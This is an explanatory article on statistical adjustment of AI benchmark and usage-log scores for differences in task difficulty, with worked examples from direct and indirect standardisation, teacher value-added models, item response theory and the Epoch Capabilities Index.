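# Adjusting AI evaluation scores for task difficulty and case mix: lessons from value-added models

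## Why can a raw score mislead when AI models face different tasks?

Developers, buyers and regulators compare AI models by giving them tasks and counting successes. An item is one scored unit of a test, such as a question, a prompt, or a longer job like repairing a bug. A model's raw score is the share of items it solves. This score depends on both the model's ability and the difficulty of the items, and the number alone does not separate the two.

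Statisticians call the make-up of the items the case mix. The term comes from medicine, where the cases are patients and a hospital that admits sicker patients will usually have more deaths. An adjusted score is an estimate of how AI models would compare on the same case mix, and an adjustment method is the statistical procedure that produces it. Education researchers have argued for decades over the same problem in value-added models, regressions that estimate a teacher's effect on test scores after allowing for pupils' earlier scores. Neither pupils nor prompts are usually assigned at random. Few writers on AI evaluation have drawn this parallel, so much of what carries over has to be worked out by analogy.

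### Where the case mix differs

When every AI model takes the same fixed benchmark, differences in item difficulty cannot explain why one scores higher than another, so raw scores compare the models fairly on those items. They may still be a poor guide to performance beyond those items. *New Report*, a February 2026 summary from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the broader population of similar questions. Two AI models can differ significantly on the first measure but not on the second, because estimates of generalized accuracy include the extra uncertainty from sampling only some of the possible questions.

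In live use, people choose which AI model to ask, so raw scores from usage logs come from self-selected groups of users and tasks. For example, Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, point out that the difficulty of a code repository may affect both which assistant a programmer chooses and whether the resulting patch works. Pinna, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing AI Coding Agents*, raise the same concern about coding agents' overall success rates.

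Software increasingly chooses which AI model handles a task. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) described a router that picked between a fast model and a slower reasoning one, partly based on the complexity of the conversation. The coding tool Cursor now classifies each request by task type and complexity, then sends demanding work to frontier models and the rest to cheaper ones. It routes hundreds of millions of coding requests a week. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare has released a similar product that scores each request for complexity, ambiguity, stakes and dependence on context, according to InfoQ's *Cloudflare Adds Auto Router to AI Gateway* (2026). If a router works as intended, the strongest model gets the hardest prompts, so its raw success rate in the logs will understate its ability. This understatement is inferred from how routers work, not measured.

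Updating a test creates a milder version of the problem. Test makers replace old questions to keep developers from training on the answers, so an AI model tested in March and another tested in September may have answered different questions under the same benchmark name.

Developers also differ in which benchmarks they report. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected public scores for 188 AI models on 316 benchmarks and found 7.6% of the possible scores. After they merged duplicates and dropped the sparsest entries, 84 AI models and 133 benchmarks remained, with 23.3% of the possible scores available. Popular AI models on popular benchmarks are over-represented, so the gaps are not random. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that developers also tend to publish the benchmarks that show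 their own AI models at their best. A raw average of the published scores therefore depends on the case mix the developer chose.

### A reversal

A raw score can be very misleading. Suppose Model A and Model B each receive 1,000 prompts, but A receives mostly easy ones and B mostly hard ones.

| | Easy prompts solved | Hard prompts solved | All prompts solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 720 of 800 (90%) | 100 of 200 (50%) | 820 of 1,000 (82%) |
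| Model B | 190 of 200 (95%) | 480 of 800 (60%) | 670 of 1,000 (67%) |

B does better than A on both easy and hard prompts, yet its raw score is 15 points lower, a pattern known as Simpson's paradox. A raw score is the average of a model's success rates on easy and hard prompts, weighted by how many of each it received. The easy-prompt rate has a weight of 0.8 in A's score of 82% and 0.2 in B's score of 67%.

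The 15-point raw gap has two parts. On A's prompts, B would have scored 88%, six points more than A did, which reflects B's greater ability. B's own prompts are harder and lower its score by 21 points, leaving it 15 points behind A.

### Direct standardisation

The most transparent repair is to apply one set of weights to everybody. An evaluator sorts the items into groups of similar difficulty, called strata, works out each AI model's success rate in each stratum, and averages those rates with weights that are the same for every AI model:

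adjusted score = sum over strata of (target share of the stratum × success rate in the stratum)

The weights describe the target mix, which is the case mix on which the evaluator wants to compare the models. With half easy and half hard prompts, A scores 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 50 = 70% and B scores 0.5 × 95 + 0.5 × 60 = 77.5%, so B now leads overall, as it does on both easy and hard prompts.

Some AI evaluators already use this method. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) tests AI models on benchmark prompts rewritten in different writing styles. Some rewrites failed, and the failure rate varied with difficulty, so the remaining set could contain too many easy questions. To correct for this, the paper averages each original prompt's score across all the AI models tested, clusters the prompts into ten strata by that average, and weights each stratum by its share of the original benchmark.

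Direct standardisation needs results in every stratum that the target includes. Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, calls this condition common support. In one public collection of web-agent results, the Llama agent had no runs on one of the four task groups, a set of visual web tasks. Reweighting cannot supply the agent's rate on that group, so Huang dropped it from the target and compared the four agents on the other three groups. This is an honest solution, but the comparison no longer covers all four groups.

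Ignoring an empty stratum, meaning a group of patients that one hospital never treats, can reverse a comparison. *Direct risk standardisation* (Nicholl, Jacques and Campbell, 2013) gives an example with two hospitals. One admits no children, and its death rates are 20% higher than the other's for the kinds of patients both treat. If an analyst leaves the term for children out of its weighted sum, this worse hospital gets an adjusted rate of 12 deaths per 100 admissions against the other's 15, and looks 20% better. Rescaling its remaining weights to sum to one gives 16, which restores the order but understates the difference.

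When cases are divided into many fine-grained groups, some groups will almost certainly be empty. Nicholl and colleagues worked with 146 English hospitals and more than 5,000 combinations of patient characteristics, and every hospital had combinations with no patients. They instead estimated each patient's risk of death and standardised over about ten or twenty bands of risk. AI evaluators could similarly group prompts by estimated difficulty instead of by every combination of topic, length and language. This requires a trustworthy estimate of difficulty. Item response theory, a family of methods that places test-takers' ability and items' difficulty on one scale, is meant to supply it.

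### Indirect standardisation and the hospital tables

Indirect standardisation does not require a reliable success rate for every AI model in every stratum. The evaluator estimates how many items an average AI model would have solved given the same prompts, and compares that estimate with the number the evaluated model solved.

In the example, A and B together solved 910 of 1,000 easy prompts and 580 of 1,000 hard ones, so the pooled rates are 91% and 58%. At those rates, A's prompts would be expected to produce 728 + 116 = 844 successes. A had 820, which is 0.97 times the expected number. B's prompts would be expected to produce 182 + 464 = 646, and B had 670, which is 1.04 times the expected number. A did slightly worse than the pooled rates predict and B slightly better, so this correction also puts B ahead.

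This kind of calculation has long been used in medicine, where case-mix adjustment developed mainly around cardiac surgery and intensive care. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter (1996), in *League Tables and Their Limitations*, describe how it reached the newspapers. In December 1990 the *New York Times* ranked hospitals by deaths linked to coronary bypass surgery. *Newsday* then used freedom-of-information law to seek the death rates of named surgeons, which became public the following year.

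New York's health department adjusted the raw rates for patients' risk. It fitted a regression to the pooled records to estimate each patient's probability of death from known risk factors, then added up those probabilities to get each surgeon's expected mortality. It divided observed by expected mortality and multiplied the result by the state average of 2.99%. In the 1993 tables, one surgeon had lost 3.26% of 276 patients and another 2.49% of 762. But the first surgeon's patients were much sicker, with an expected mortality of 4.06% against 2.17%. The adjusted rates were 2.40% and 3.43%, which reverses the order. Neither order is certain, because the 95% intervals overlap widely, running from about 1.1% to 4.6% for the first surgeon and from about 2.1% to 5.4% for the second.

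Goldstein and Spiegelhalter preferred the phrase "adjusted comparison" to "value added". They argued that there is no absolute scale for measuring how much a school or hospital has added, so an analyst can only compare institutions with each other, given what each started with. The same holds for AI models. B's ratio of 1.04 depends as much on the other AI models in the pool as on B itself, and it would be lower in a stronger pool.

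Two indirect ratios are also not strictly comparable with each other, because each one averages an AI model's performance relative to the pool in each stratum, using weights from that model's own prompts. Easy prompts account for 86% of A's expected successes but only 28% of B's. If an exact copy of Model A had received B's prompts, it would have solved 180 easy and 400 hard ones. That total of 580, against 646 expected at the same pooled rates, gives the copy a ratio of 0.90, compared with 0.97 for the original.

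Nicholl and colleagues give an example in which two hospitals have identical death rates for every type of patient but receive mortality ratios of 105 and 112, where 100 is the national standard. *Hospital Standardized Mortality Ratio* (Pouw, Peelen and colleagues, 2013) gives a more extreme example, with ratios of 136 and 61. The distortion disappears only if each hospital is better or worse than the standard by the same proportion for every type of patient, or if the hospitals have the same mix of patients.

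In a study of 61 Dutch hospitals, this error was small. Pouw and colleagues recalculated the hospitals' ratios as if each had the average share of urgent admissions. The ratios changed by between −2.6% and +5.5%, and no hospital moved between the categories of better than expected, worse than expected and neither. However, the hospitals were fairly alike. In the middle half of them, between 60% and 68% of admissions were urgent. A router that sends hard prompts to one AI model and easy prompts to another could create a much wider split, so the error may be larger for AI models.

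### On which mix should the AI models be compared?

The even mix used above was a choice that the data did not require. The choice does not affect whether A or B ranks higher, because B is better in both strata and therefore leads on any mix. B's lead is 6 points on A's mix, 7.5 on the even mix and 9 on B's own.

An invented Model C solves 99% of easy prompts and 50% of hard ones. On the even mix, B beats C by 77.5% to 74.5%, but if 80% of the prompts are easy, C wins by 89.2% to 88%. The two models tie when about 71% of prompts are easy, and C leads above that share. Neither ranking is more correct, and more data would not settle which model is better unless the mix of work is specified. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter illustrated the same situation with two schools, one better for pupils with low scores on arrival and the other for pupils with high ones.

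Huang uses this to measure how fragile a lead is by finding the smallest change in the target mix that would erase it. Starting from the even mix, a shift of about 21 percentage points from hard to easy prompts erases B's lead over C, but no shift erases B's lead over A.

Real benchmarks suggest that the choice of target task mix often changes scores more than it changes conclusions. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 software repairs drawn unevenly from 12 code repositories. When Huang gave each repository equal weight, scores moved by up to 12 points across 134 submissions. One submission fell from 79.2% to 76.8% and was overtaken by another that fell from 78.8% to 78.0%. But the intervals around the two adjusted scores overlap almost entirely, and of the 45 pairs among the top ten, Huang judged 39 too close to call and only one sensitive to the target. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference*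 (2026) applied three subject weightings to MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and found that they changed the scores but not the ranking. In both benchmarks, every AI model faced the same items, so these results are weaker evidence about logs and routed traffic, where models may face different tasks.

The right target mix depends on the decision. A company choosing a coding assistant should weight tasks by how often its own programmers encounter them, which may differ greatly from the mix in a public leaderboard or another company's logs. A developer checking whether a new version has improved should use the same mix for every version. In either case, the evaluator should fix the target mix before seeing the results, because someone who chose the weights afterwards could make either B or C the winner.

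## How do value-added models adjust the scores of teachers?

Like the New York surgeons' tables, value-added models compare actual results with predicted ones. An analyst predicts what each pupil would score with an average teacher, then subtracts that prediction from the pupil's actual score, rather than dividing by it as the surgeons' tables do.

The most important predictor is the pupil's score on the previous year's test. *Value-Added Modeling* (Koedel, Mihaly and Rockoff, 2015) describes prior achievement as a rough summary of what shaped a pupil's learning up to that point, including family, earlier schooling and, in some versions, ability.

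### From test scores to a teacher's estimate

Gilbert, Himmelsbach and colleagues (2025), in *Item-Level Heterogeneity in Value Added Models*, write a simple version of the regression, which in words is:

end-of-year score = constant + b × prior score + teacher effect + pupil residual

The coefficient b is the predicted difference in end-of-year score for each one-point difference in prior score. Analysts usually rescale each test to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, so a score of 0.20 is a fifth of a standard deviation above average.

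Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2013), in *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers I*, applied a fuller, three-step version to records from a large US city school district. They first predicted each pupil's score from earlier maths and English scores, ethnicity, gender, age, absences, suspensions, special education status, limited English proficiency and whether the pupil had repeated a grade. They also controlled for class size and for the average prior scores and traits of the class and school. The pupil's residual is the actual score minus this prediction.

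The South Carolina Department of Education's *South Carolina Teacher Value-Added Technical Report* (2025) gives b as 0.787 for fourth-grade maths in 2024–25. Leaving the other controls aside, a pupil who started 0.5 standard deviations above average has a predicted score of 0.39. If that pupil scores 0.60, the residual is 0.21. A pupil who started 1.0 below average has a predicted score of −0.79, so a score of −0.60 gives a residual of 0.19. The two pupils' scores are 1.2 standard deviations apart, but they count almost equally in their teachers' favour.

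A gain-score model subtracts the prior score from the current one, which would give these pupils very different gains of 0.10 and 0.40. This is equivalent to fixing b at 1. Koedel and colleagues report that b is typically 0.6 to 0.8 when analysts do not correct for measurement error in the prior test. When b is below 1, low scorers tend to move towards the average whoever teaches them, so raw gains overstate the effectiveness of teachers who start with low-scoring classes.

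An analyst can also estimate b badly. If the best teachers teach the pupils with the highest prior scores, those pupils do well partly because of their teachers, but a regression that leaves out who taught whom attributes their whole advantage to their prior scores. Chetty and colleagues avoided this error by estimating the coefficients from differences among pupils of the same teacher.

The same error occurs in the earlier example of Models A and B. When the two models' results are pooled, the success rate falls by 33 points from easy to hard prompts, but it falls by 40 points within A and 35 within B. The pooled fall is too small because the stronger model received most of the hard prompts. Adjusting with the pooled figure puts B 4.8 points ahead of A. Adjusting with the average of the two within-model falls, 37.5 points, puts B 7.5 points ahead, which is its lead on the even mix. The choice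 mattered little in the school data, where the two ways of estimating the coefficients gave teacher estimates with a correlation of 0.98.

In the second step, the analyst averages the residuals of each teacher's pupils. If a teacher's pupils score 0.20 higher than predicted on average, the teacher's mean residual is 0.20.

The third step turns these averages into a forecast. Chetty and colleagues predicted a teacher's effect in a given year from the teacher's classes in other years, giving more weight to nearby years. They left out the year itself because a lucky class would otherwise raise both the forecast and the result used to check it. South Carolina aims to describe the year just finished, so it uses that year's pupils and makes no forecast from other years.

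### What the controls must capture

The residuals isolate a teacher's effect only if the controls capture everything that affects both which teacher a pupil gets and the pupil's later scores. Economists call this assumption selection on observables, and it does not require random assignment. A principal may send struggling pupils to the same teacher every year, and the estimates will still be sound if prior scores and the other controls fully account for those pupils' difficulties. Chetty and colleagues formally state the assumption as a requirement that the remaining unobserved influences on scores be balanced across teachers with different estimates.

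Bias arises when principals assign students to teachers using information that the analyst lacks. If a child's parents separate over the summer, last spring's test cannot reflect it. A principal who places several such children with the same patient teacher will lower that teacher's estimate. Economists have long disputed how much of this bias remains in practice.

In South Carolina, teachers' estimates are almost uncorrelated with their pupils' prior attainment, race and economic disadvantage. The South Carolina Department of Education notes that this is expected, because the regression already controls for class averages of those traits. The low correlations therefore can't be used to check whether traits missing from the regression bias the estimates.

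Even with perfect controls, the estimate may reflect more than the teacher's own effect. Koedel and colleagues point out that parents can respond to the teacher their child gets. If parents hire a tutor because the teacher is weak, the tutor's work raises the teacher's estimate.

### Shrinkage

A class's mean residual also reflects luck, such as illness on the day of the test or good guesses. Shrinkage adjusts for this by pulling each estimate towards the average in proportion to its unreliability.

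Suppose a class of 25 has a mean residual of 0.20. The true effects of teachers vary with a variance of 0.02, and pupils' residuals within a class have a variance of 0.30. Averaging over 25 pupils cuts that pupil variance to 0.30 / 25 = 0.012. Reliability, the share of the variance in estimates that reflects real differences between teachers, is then:

reliability = 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.012) = 0.625

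The average teacher's effect is zero by construction, so the shrunken estimate is 0.625 × 0.20 = 0.125. These figures are invented but realistic. For fifth-grade English, the South Carolina Department of Education estimated a teacher variance of 0.014, a noise variance of 0.009 and a reliability of 0.623.

Shrinkage can change the order of two teachers. If a second teacher has only ten pupils and a mean residual of 0.25, the noise variance is 0.03 and the reliability is 0.4. The second teacher's shrunken estimate is then 0.10, which is below the first teacher's 0.125 even though the second teacher's unadjusted mean was higher. Without shrinkage, teachers with few pupils are overrepresented at both ends of a ranking, because small classes produce more extreme averages by chance.

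Shrinkage reduces the typical error across all teachers, but it biases the estimates for unusual teachers with little data toward the average. If the second teacher's true effect were 0.30, for example, the shrunken estimate would average only 0.12 over many possible classes of ten. Koedel and colleagues found that researchers increasingly used shrinkage, but cited two studies in which it improved accuracy little.

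The calculation above also assumes that pupils' luck is independent. But a burst pipe or a disruptive classmate can affect a whole class, so Chetty and colleagues include a separate term for such class shocks. If these shocks have a variance of 0.008, the total noise variance in the example rises from 0.012 to 0.020, reliability falls to 0.5 and the estimate shrinks to 0.10. Adding pupils to the class would not remove the shock, but averaging over more classes would reduce its effect. With four such classes, reliability would be 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.020 / 4) = 0.8.

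Reported reliabilities depend on what the analyst counts as noise. South Carolina reported 0.82 to 0.90 in maths and 0.62 to 0.71 in English, but it counted only randomness in individual pupils' growth as noise. Chetty and colleagues measured how well a teacher's class average in elementary maths predicted the same teacher's average in another year, and found a reliability of 0.43 one year ahead and 0.25 seven years ahead. Both shocks that affect a whole class and real changes in a teacher's effectiveness lower these figures.

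The same shrinkage arithmetic applies wherever an analyst compares many units with limited data. *Automatic Inference for Value-Added Regressions* lists uses for hospitals, nursing homes, places and firms. Schools usually need less shrinkage than teachers because they have more pupils. In *Shrink Responsibly* (2026), the average multiplier, where 1 means no shrinkage, was about 0.81 in one sample of schools and 0.94 in another.

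### From a research question to teacher ratings

Value-added models began as a way to find out whether teachers differ at all. In *Teacher Characteristics and Gains in Student Achievement*, Hanushek (1971) asked "do teachers count?" He studied third graders in one school district because earlier data sets lacked accurate histories of individual pupils. Chetty and colleagues credit this paper and a 1975 study by Richard Murnane with pioneering the approach. Value-added modeling became common in research and policy in the early 2000s, according to Kappan's *Measuring the quality of the teacher workforce*.

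The No Child Left Behind Act of 2002 made wider use of value-added models possible. It required regular tests and held schools responsible for the results, and states later used those tests to estimate the effects of individual teachers. *Putting Teacher Evaluation Systems on the Map* (Close, Amrein-Beardsley and Collins, 2020) describes how the federal government encouraged this by offering states money through a programme called Race to the Top and by releasing them from some of the 2002 law's targets if they adopted stricter teacher evaluations. Between 2009 and 2015, the number of states using data on pupils' growth to evaluate teachers rose from 15 to 43 (Education Week, 2017). Some states tied pay, tenure or dismissal to the results, which led to lawsuits.

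The Every Student Succeeds Act of 2015 returned control of teacher evaluation to the states. The number of states requiring growth data then fell to 34 by 2019, according to Education Week (2019). *State of the States 2022* (2022), a report by the National Council on Teacher Quality, which favours such measures, put the number at 30. These counts overstate the use of value-added models, because "growth" can also mean progress towards goals that teachers set for their own pupils.

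Close and colleagues counted how many of the 50 states and the District of Columbia used statewide value-added or similar statistical growth measures for teachers. The number fell from 21 in 2012 to 15 in 2018, while the number explicitly not using them rose from 7 to 22. However, *Evaluating the validity evidence surrounding the use of value-added models* (Amrein-Beardsley, Lavery and colleagues, 2023) found that few local education agencies had stopped using them. Both findings can be true, since ten states had left the decision to their districts by 2018.

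States also kept measuring growth for whole schools. All but five publish such measures, according to the Senate HELP Committee's *Informing Parents and Policymakers Through School-Level Academic Growth Indicators*, a request for comments that closed in February 2026. Most of the published measures are simpler than value-added models. EdTrust's *Joint Comment on Measuring Student Academic Growth* (2026) reports that in 2024 only eight states used value-added models in their school accountability systems. Another 24 used student growth percentiles, which rank each pupil's progress against that of pupils with similar earlier scores.

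### Teachers and AI models

The parts of a value-added model have rough counterparts in AI evaluation. The correspondence is an analogy, not an established result.

| In schools | In AI evaluation |
|---|---|
| Teacher | AI model |
| Pupil | Prompt or other item |
| Class | Set of prompts that one AI model receives |
| Prior score | Estimate of the prompt's difficulty |
| End-of-year score | Success or failure on the prompt |
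| School year | Test release |
| Principals and parents who influence assignment | Users and routers who choose the AI model |

By analogy, an evaluator could predict success on each prompt from its difficulty, average the residuals for each AI model and shrink the averages that rest on few prompts. The analogy fails in several places, and some of the differences between teaching and AI evaluation favour the AI evaluator.

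The largest advantage of evaluating AI models rather than teachers is that an evaluator can give every model the same prompt, and do so repeatedly. A pupil has one teacher for a given year, so nobody can observe how that pupil would have done with another. A National Academies workshop report on value-added methods describes estimating this unseen outcome as a primary goal. For AI models, the evaluator can often observe it directly. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, gave 16 AI models the same transcripts of maths lessons and asked each to rate the teaching. Repeated runs also show how much an AI model's answers vary by chance, whereas analysts of teachers have to infer chance variation from differences between pupils. Usage logs lack direct comparisons, as school data do, because each prompt has usually gone to only one AI model.

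Difficulty estimates are weaker controls than prior scores. A teacher cannot have affected the results of a test that pupils took before the teacher arrived, but evaluators often estimate an item's difficulty from the answers of AI models, including the one under evaluation. Suppose only one of five models solves an item. The success rate across all five is 0.2, so the successful model beats the prediction by 0.8. If the evaluator leaves that model out, the predicted rate is 0 and the model beats it by 1. Chetty and colleagues similarly exclude the year they want to predict. Leaving the model out does not help if the other four share a weakness that makes an ordinary item look hard.

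AI models' answers can still indicate how difficult a task is. In *From Evaluated Models to Evaluation Aids* (2026), the pass rates of ten AI models on programming exam problems had a rank correlation of 0.866 with students' pass rates. An evaluator can also estimate difficulty from the prompt before any AI model answers, which is closer to how a student's prior score is measured before the teaching being evaluated. *Multimodal Language Models as Text-to-Image Model Evaluators* (2025) adjusted image generators' scores based on the number of words in each prompt. But the paper uses word count to indicate how much its own procedure had made a prompt more demanding, not as a general measure of difficulty.

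In a long conversation, an AI model's answers may influence even the prompts that follow. For example, a user whose coding assistant fails may break the task into easier pieces. Adjusting for the difficulty of those later prompts could hide the failure that led the user to simplify the task.

Value-added models usually rescale scores within each year, so they compare teachers with their contemporaries and remove any general rise in achievement. If an evaluator rescaled AI scores within each test release, an unchanged AI model would appear to decline as stronger competitors arrived. Running the same AI model on two releases can help put their scores on a common scale, because the model's weights stay fixed, whereas a teacher's effectiveness may change over time.

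Finally, shrinkage needs a sensible average to pull scores towards. South Carolina estimated the spread of teacher effects in fourth-grade maths from 2,775 teachers doing much the same job. An AI evaluation may include only a few dozen AI models, ranging from small ones that run on a phone to the largest available. Pulling a frontier model with few results towards the average of that group could badly understate its ability. An evaluator could instead shrink towards the average for AI models of similar size and date, but would then have even fewer models from which to estimate the spread.

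## How is prompt difficulty estimated and taken out of a score?

Sorting prompts into strata and predicting success with a regression both require a difficulty figure for every prompt. Item response theory uses the answers to estimate the difficulty of the items and the ability of the test-takers together. Education researchers developed it to compare students who had sat different exams.

### From percentages to a common scale

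Percentages are awkward to adjust directly. If a hard test costs an AI model 20 points, an evaluator can add 20 points to a score of 50% but not to a score of 90%. Odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, have no such ceiling. The simplest form of item response theory, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, assumes that a harder item divides every AI model's odds by the same factor:

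odds of success = e^ability / e^difficulty

Taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction, so the log odds equal ability minus difficulty. Converting the odds back into a probability gives the Rasch formula:

P(correct) = logistic(ability − difficulty) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

Suppose an AI model scores 73% on a test whose items all have difficulty 0. Its odds are 0.73 / 0.27 = 2.7, and the natural logarithm of 2.7 is about 1, so its ability is 1. Another AI model scores 50% on a test whose items all have difficulty 1. Its log odds are 0, and adding the test's difficulty gives it an ability of 1 too. The 23-point gap between the raw scores comes entirely from the difference in test difficulty. The evaluator then uses the formula to convert ability into an expected percentage on a target mix of items. If half the items have difficulty 0 and half have difficulty 1, both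 AI models should score about 61.5%.

The assumption that a prompt is equally hard for every AI model fits some models better than others. In the earlier example, moving from easy to hard prompts lowers the log odds of success by similar amounts for Model A (2.2) and Model B (2.5). Model C, which solves 99% of easy prompts and 50% of hard ones, drops by 4.6. If the evaluator estimates the difficulty gap from A and B, the best-fitting single ability for C predicts success rates of about 93% on easy prompts and 56% on hard ones, which puts C below B on every mix of prompts. C actually scores higher than B whenever more than about 71% of the prompts are easy.

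The Rasch formula also treats all items as equally good at separating strong AI models from weak ones. The two-parameter form gives each item a discrimination, or slope, as well as a difficulty:

P(correct) = logistic(discrimination × (ability − difficulty))

The research organisation Epoch AI uses this formula for an index of AI capability. Its *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty on the index, 145.4, but different slopes. The slope is 0.08 for WeirdML, a set of machine-learning tasks, and 0.21 for the puzzle test ARC-AGI. An AI model with an ability of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while one with an ability of 150 should score 59% and 72%. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 points of ability on WeirdML but only 13 on ARC-AGI. A steep test therefore measures ability precisely near its own difficulty but provides little information about AI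 models far above or below it, which all score close to 100% or 0%.

An evaluator usually knows neither the abilities nor the difficulties at the start. In *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, Takayama and Shimizu (2026) hold the item parameters fixed and find the abilities that best explain the answers, then hold the abilities fixed and find the best item parameters, and repeat until the values settle. The evaluator also has to choose a zero point and a unit, because the answers determine only relative positions. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, as does doubling them while halving every discrimination.

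Good estimates of difficulty need many test-takers. A school test may have thousands, but Takayama and Shimizu point out that an AI evaluation may have only tens or hundreds of distinct models, often fewer than the number of items. Asking the same model again reduces the noise in its answers but does not add a new test-taker.

### Comparing AI models that share no items

The formula can compare AI models that took entirely different tests, as long as something connects the tests. In this invented example, Models D and F took different tests, and Model E connects the two tests because it took both.

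| | Test 1 | Test 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model D | 73% | no result |
| Model E | 50% | 27% |
| Model F | no result | 50% |

If the difficulty of Test 1 is set to 0, Model D has an ability of 1 and Model E has an ability of 0. Model E's 27% on Test 2 corresponds to log odds of −1, so Test 2 has a difficulty of 1. Model F scored 50% on that test, which gives it an ability of 1, the same as Model D's.

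This procedure is called linking, and Model E is the anchor, the unchanged element that connects the two tests. Shared questions can also be the anchor. If both tests contained the same 30 questions, the results of D and F on those questions would connect the scales. Links can also form a chain, with one AI model connecting the first test to the second and another connecting the second to the third. If nothing connected the tests that D and F took, an evaluator could add any constant to both F's ability and the difficulty of Test 2 without changing any prediction, so the comparison between D and F would be arbitrary.

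A chain that runs through only one AI model is almost as bad. F's position relative to D depends entirely on E. Suppose E is unusually good at the kind of task in Test 2 and scores 40% instead of 27%. The fit then gives Test 2 a difficulty of 0.4 and F an ability of 0.4, which is 0.6 too low. Adding more questions to Test 2 would not correct this, and the ability estimate for every other AI model with results only on Test 2 would also be 0.6 too low. If ten AI models had taken both tests and only one were unusual in this way, the error would be roughly 0.06.

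Chance also makes the estimate of Test 2's difficulty imprecise. With 50 questions in each test, an estimate based on E's two scores has a standard error of about 0.43. Even if E had no special talent for either test, the 95% interval would run from about 0.2 to 1.8.

Linking also assumes that the anchor worked under the same conditions both times. Takayama and Shimizu combined results on the multiple-choice test MMLU from two public leaderboards. One recorded the probability that each AI model assigned to the correct answer, and the other recorded only whether its answer was right. Some AI models appeared on both, which linked the two sets, but estimated abilities shifted systematically between the two testing procedures. A different prompt or answer format can change how an AI model performs, so part of an apparent difference in difficulty may come from the procedure.

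### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index is a large public application of linking. It combines 41 benchmarks into one scale, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and treats each benchmark as if it were a single item:

expected score = logistic(slope × (capability − difficulty))

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 1,324 scores from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks. These scores cover only about 19% of the possible pairings of AI model and benchmark, or roughly seven scores per AI model. Some came from Epoch AI's own tests, which use a consistent set-up. Others came from outside sources, where AI models may have been tested with different prompts and tools on the same benchmark.

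To offset developers' selective reporting, Epoch AI includes results from its own tests and from independent leaderboards, which include unfavorable scores as well as favorable ones. This does not help when a developer has tuned an AI model to the benchmarks.

Ho and colleagues fitted all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once by least squares, which minimises the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores. The current version uses a Bayesian fit. It starts with wide, flat distributions for capability and difficulty, then uses the scores to find which combinations of capability, difficulty and slope are plausible. It does not use an AI model's release date, developer or computing power. Each benchmark has its own noise level, so an erratic result on a noisy benchmark counts for less. The published value is the average of the plausible capabilities, with an interval containing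 90% of them.

Epoch AI includes an AI model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, after adjusting for each benchmark's scoring range. Scores below 10% or above 90% still count for the AI models that qualify, but they tell us less about exact ability. For example, an AI model that fails every test could be slightly too weak for them or far too weak.

Epoch AI defined the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which is the only reason these two scores have no uncertainty. The intervals for other AI models describe their positions relative to this pair. Within a given benchmark, a ten-point gain always changes the log odds by the same amount. That amount varies between benchmarks because their slopes differ, so the same gain multiplies the odds by about eight on ARC-AGI and by about two on WeirdML.

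The raw scores behind a single index value can be far apart. In data published by Epoch AI, one version of GPT-5 mini had an index value of 142, but it scored 78% on a set of competition maths problems and 19% on FrontierMath, a much harder maths benchmark.

In data Epoch AI collected on 1 September 2026, Claude Fable 5 had the highest score, 162.5, followed by GPT-5.5 Pro with 161.7, Claude Opus 5 with 161.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 161.1. The order of the four is uncertain because the 90% interval for Fable 5, 159.3 to 165.8, includes the other three scores. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without this kind of reasoning.

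The lead has since changed. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put GPT-6 Astra at 166, Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. Sol's value had risen by about a point. Epoch AI refits all the values together when new results arrive, so an AI model's value can change without that model being retested. Anyone tracking progress should therefore take all the values from the same release of the index.

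The index ranks AI models on a common scale of benchmark difficulty, but a top place does not establish that a model can do a particular job. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra now hold the top two places. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested both, along with four other AI models, on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

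Some values are much less certain than others. In the September data, Qwen3-Max had a value of 143.8 and an interval from 140.5 to 157.8, more than 17 points wide. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released the same month, had a similar value of 145.0 but an interval only 4.3 points wide. StableLM-Tuned-Alpha-7B, a small AI model from 2023, had an interval from 32.6 to 71.8. Epoch AI, which had not yet adopted the Bayesian fit, calculated these intervals by refitting the index to 500 resampled versions of the data. The wide intervals probably mean that a model has few informative scores, so its value changes a lot depending on which ones are in the sample.

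The difficulty of the newest benchmarks is also uncertain. Ho and colleagues think their method somewhat overestimates it because few AI models have scored well on these benchmarks. The logistic curve is flat near a score of zero, so a small change in score there implies a large change in difficulty. Moving from 1% to 2% changes the log odds by 0.70, while moving from 50% to 51% changes them by only 0.04. A few lucky answers or faulty questions can therefore greatly change the estimated difficulty of a very hard benchmark.

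According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, Anthropic built its internal version of the index using about 300 AI models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results connect the internal and public data, so Anthropic's values can't be compared directly with the public ones, even though both versions use the same kind of formula.

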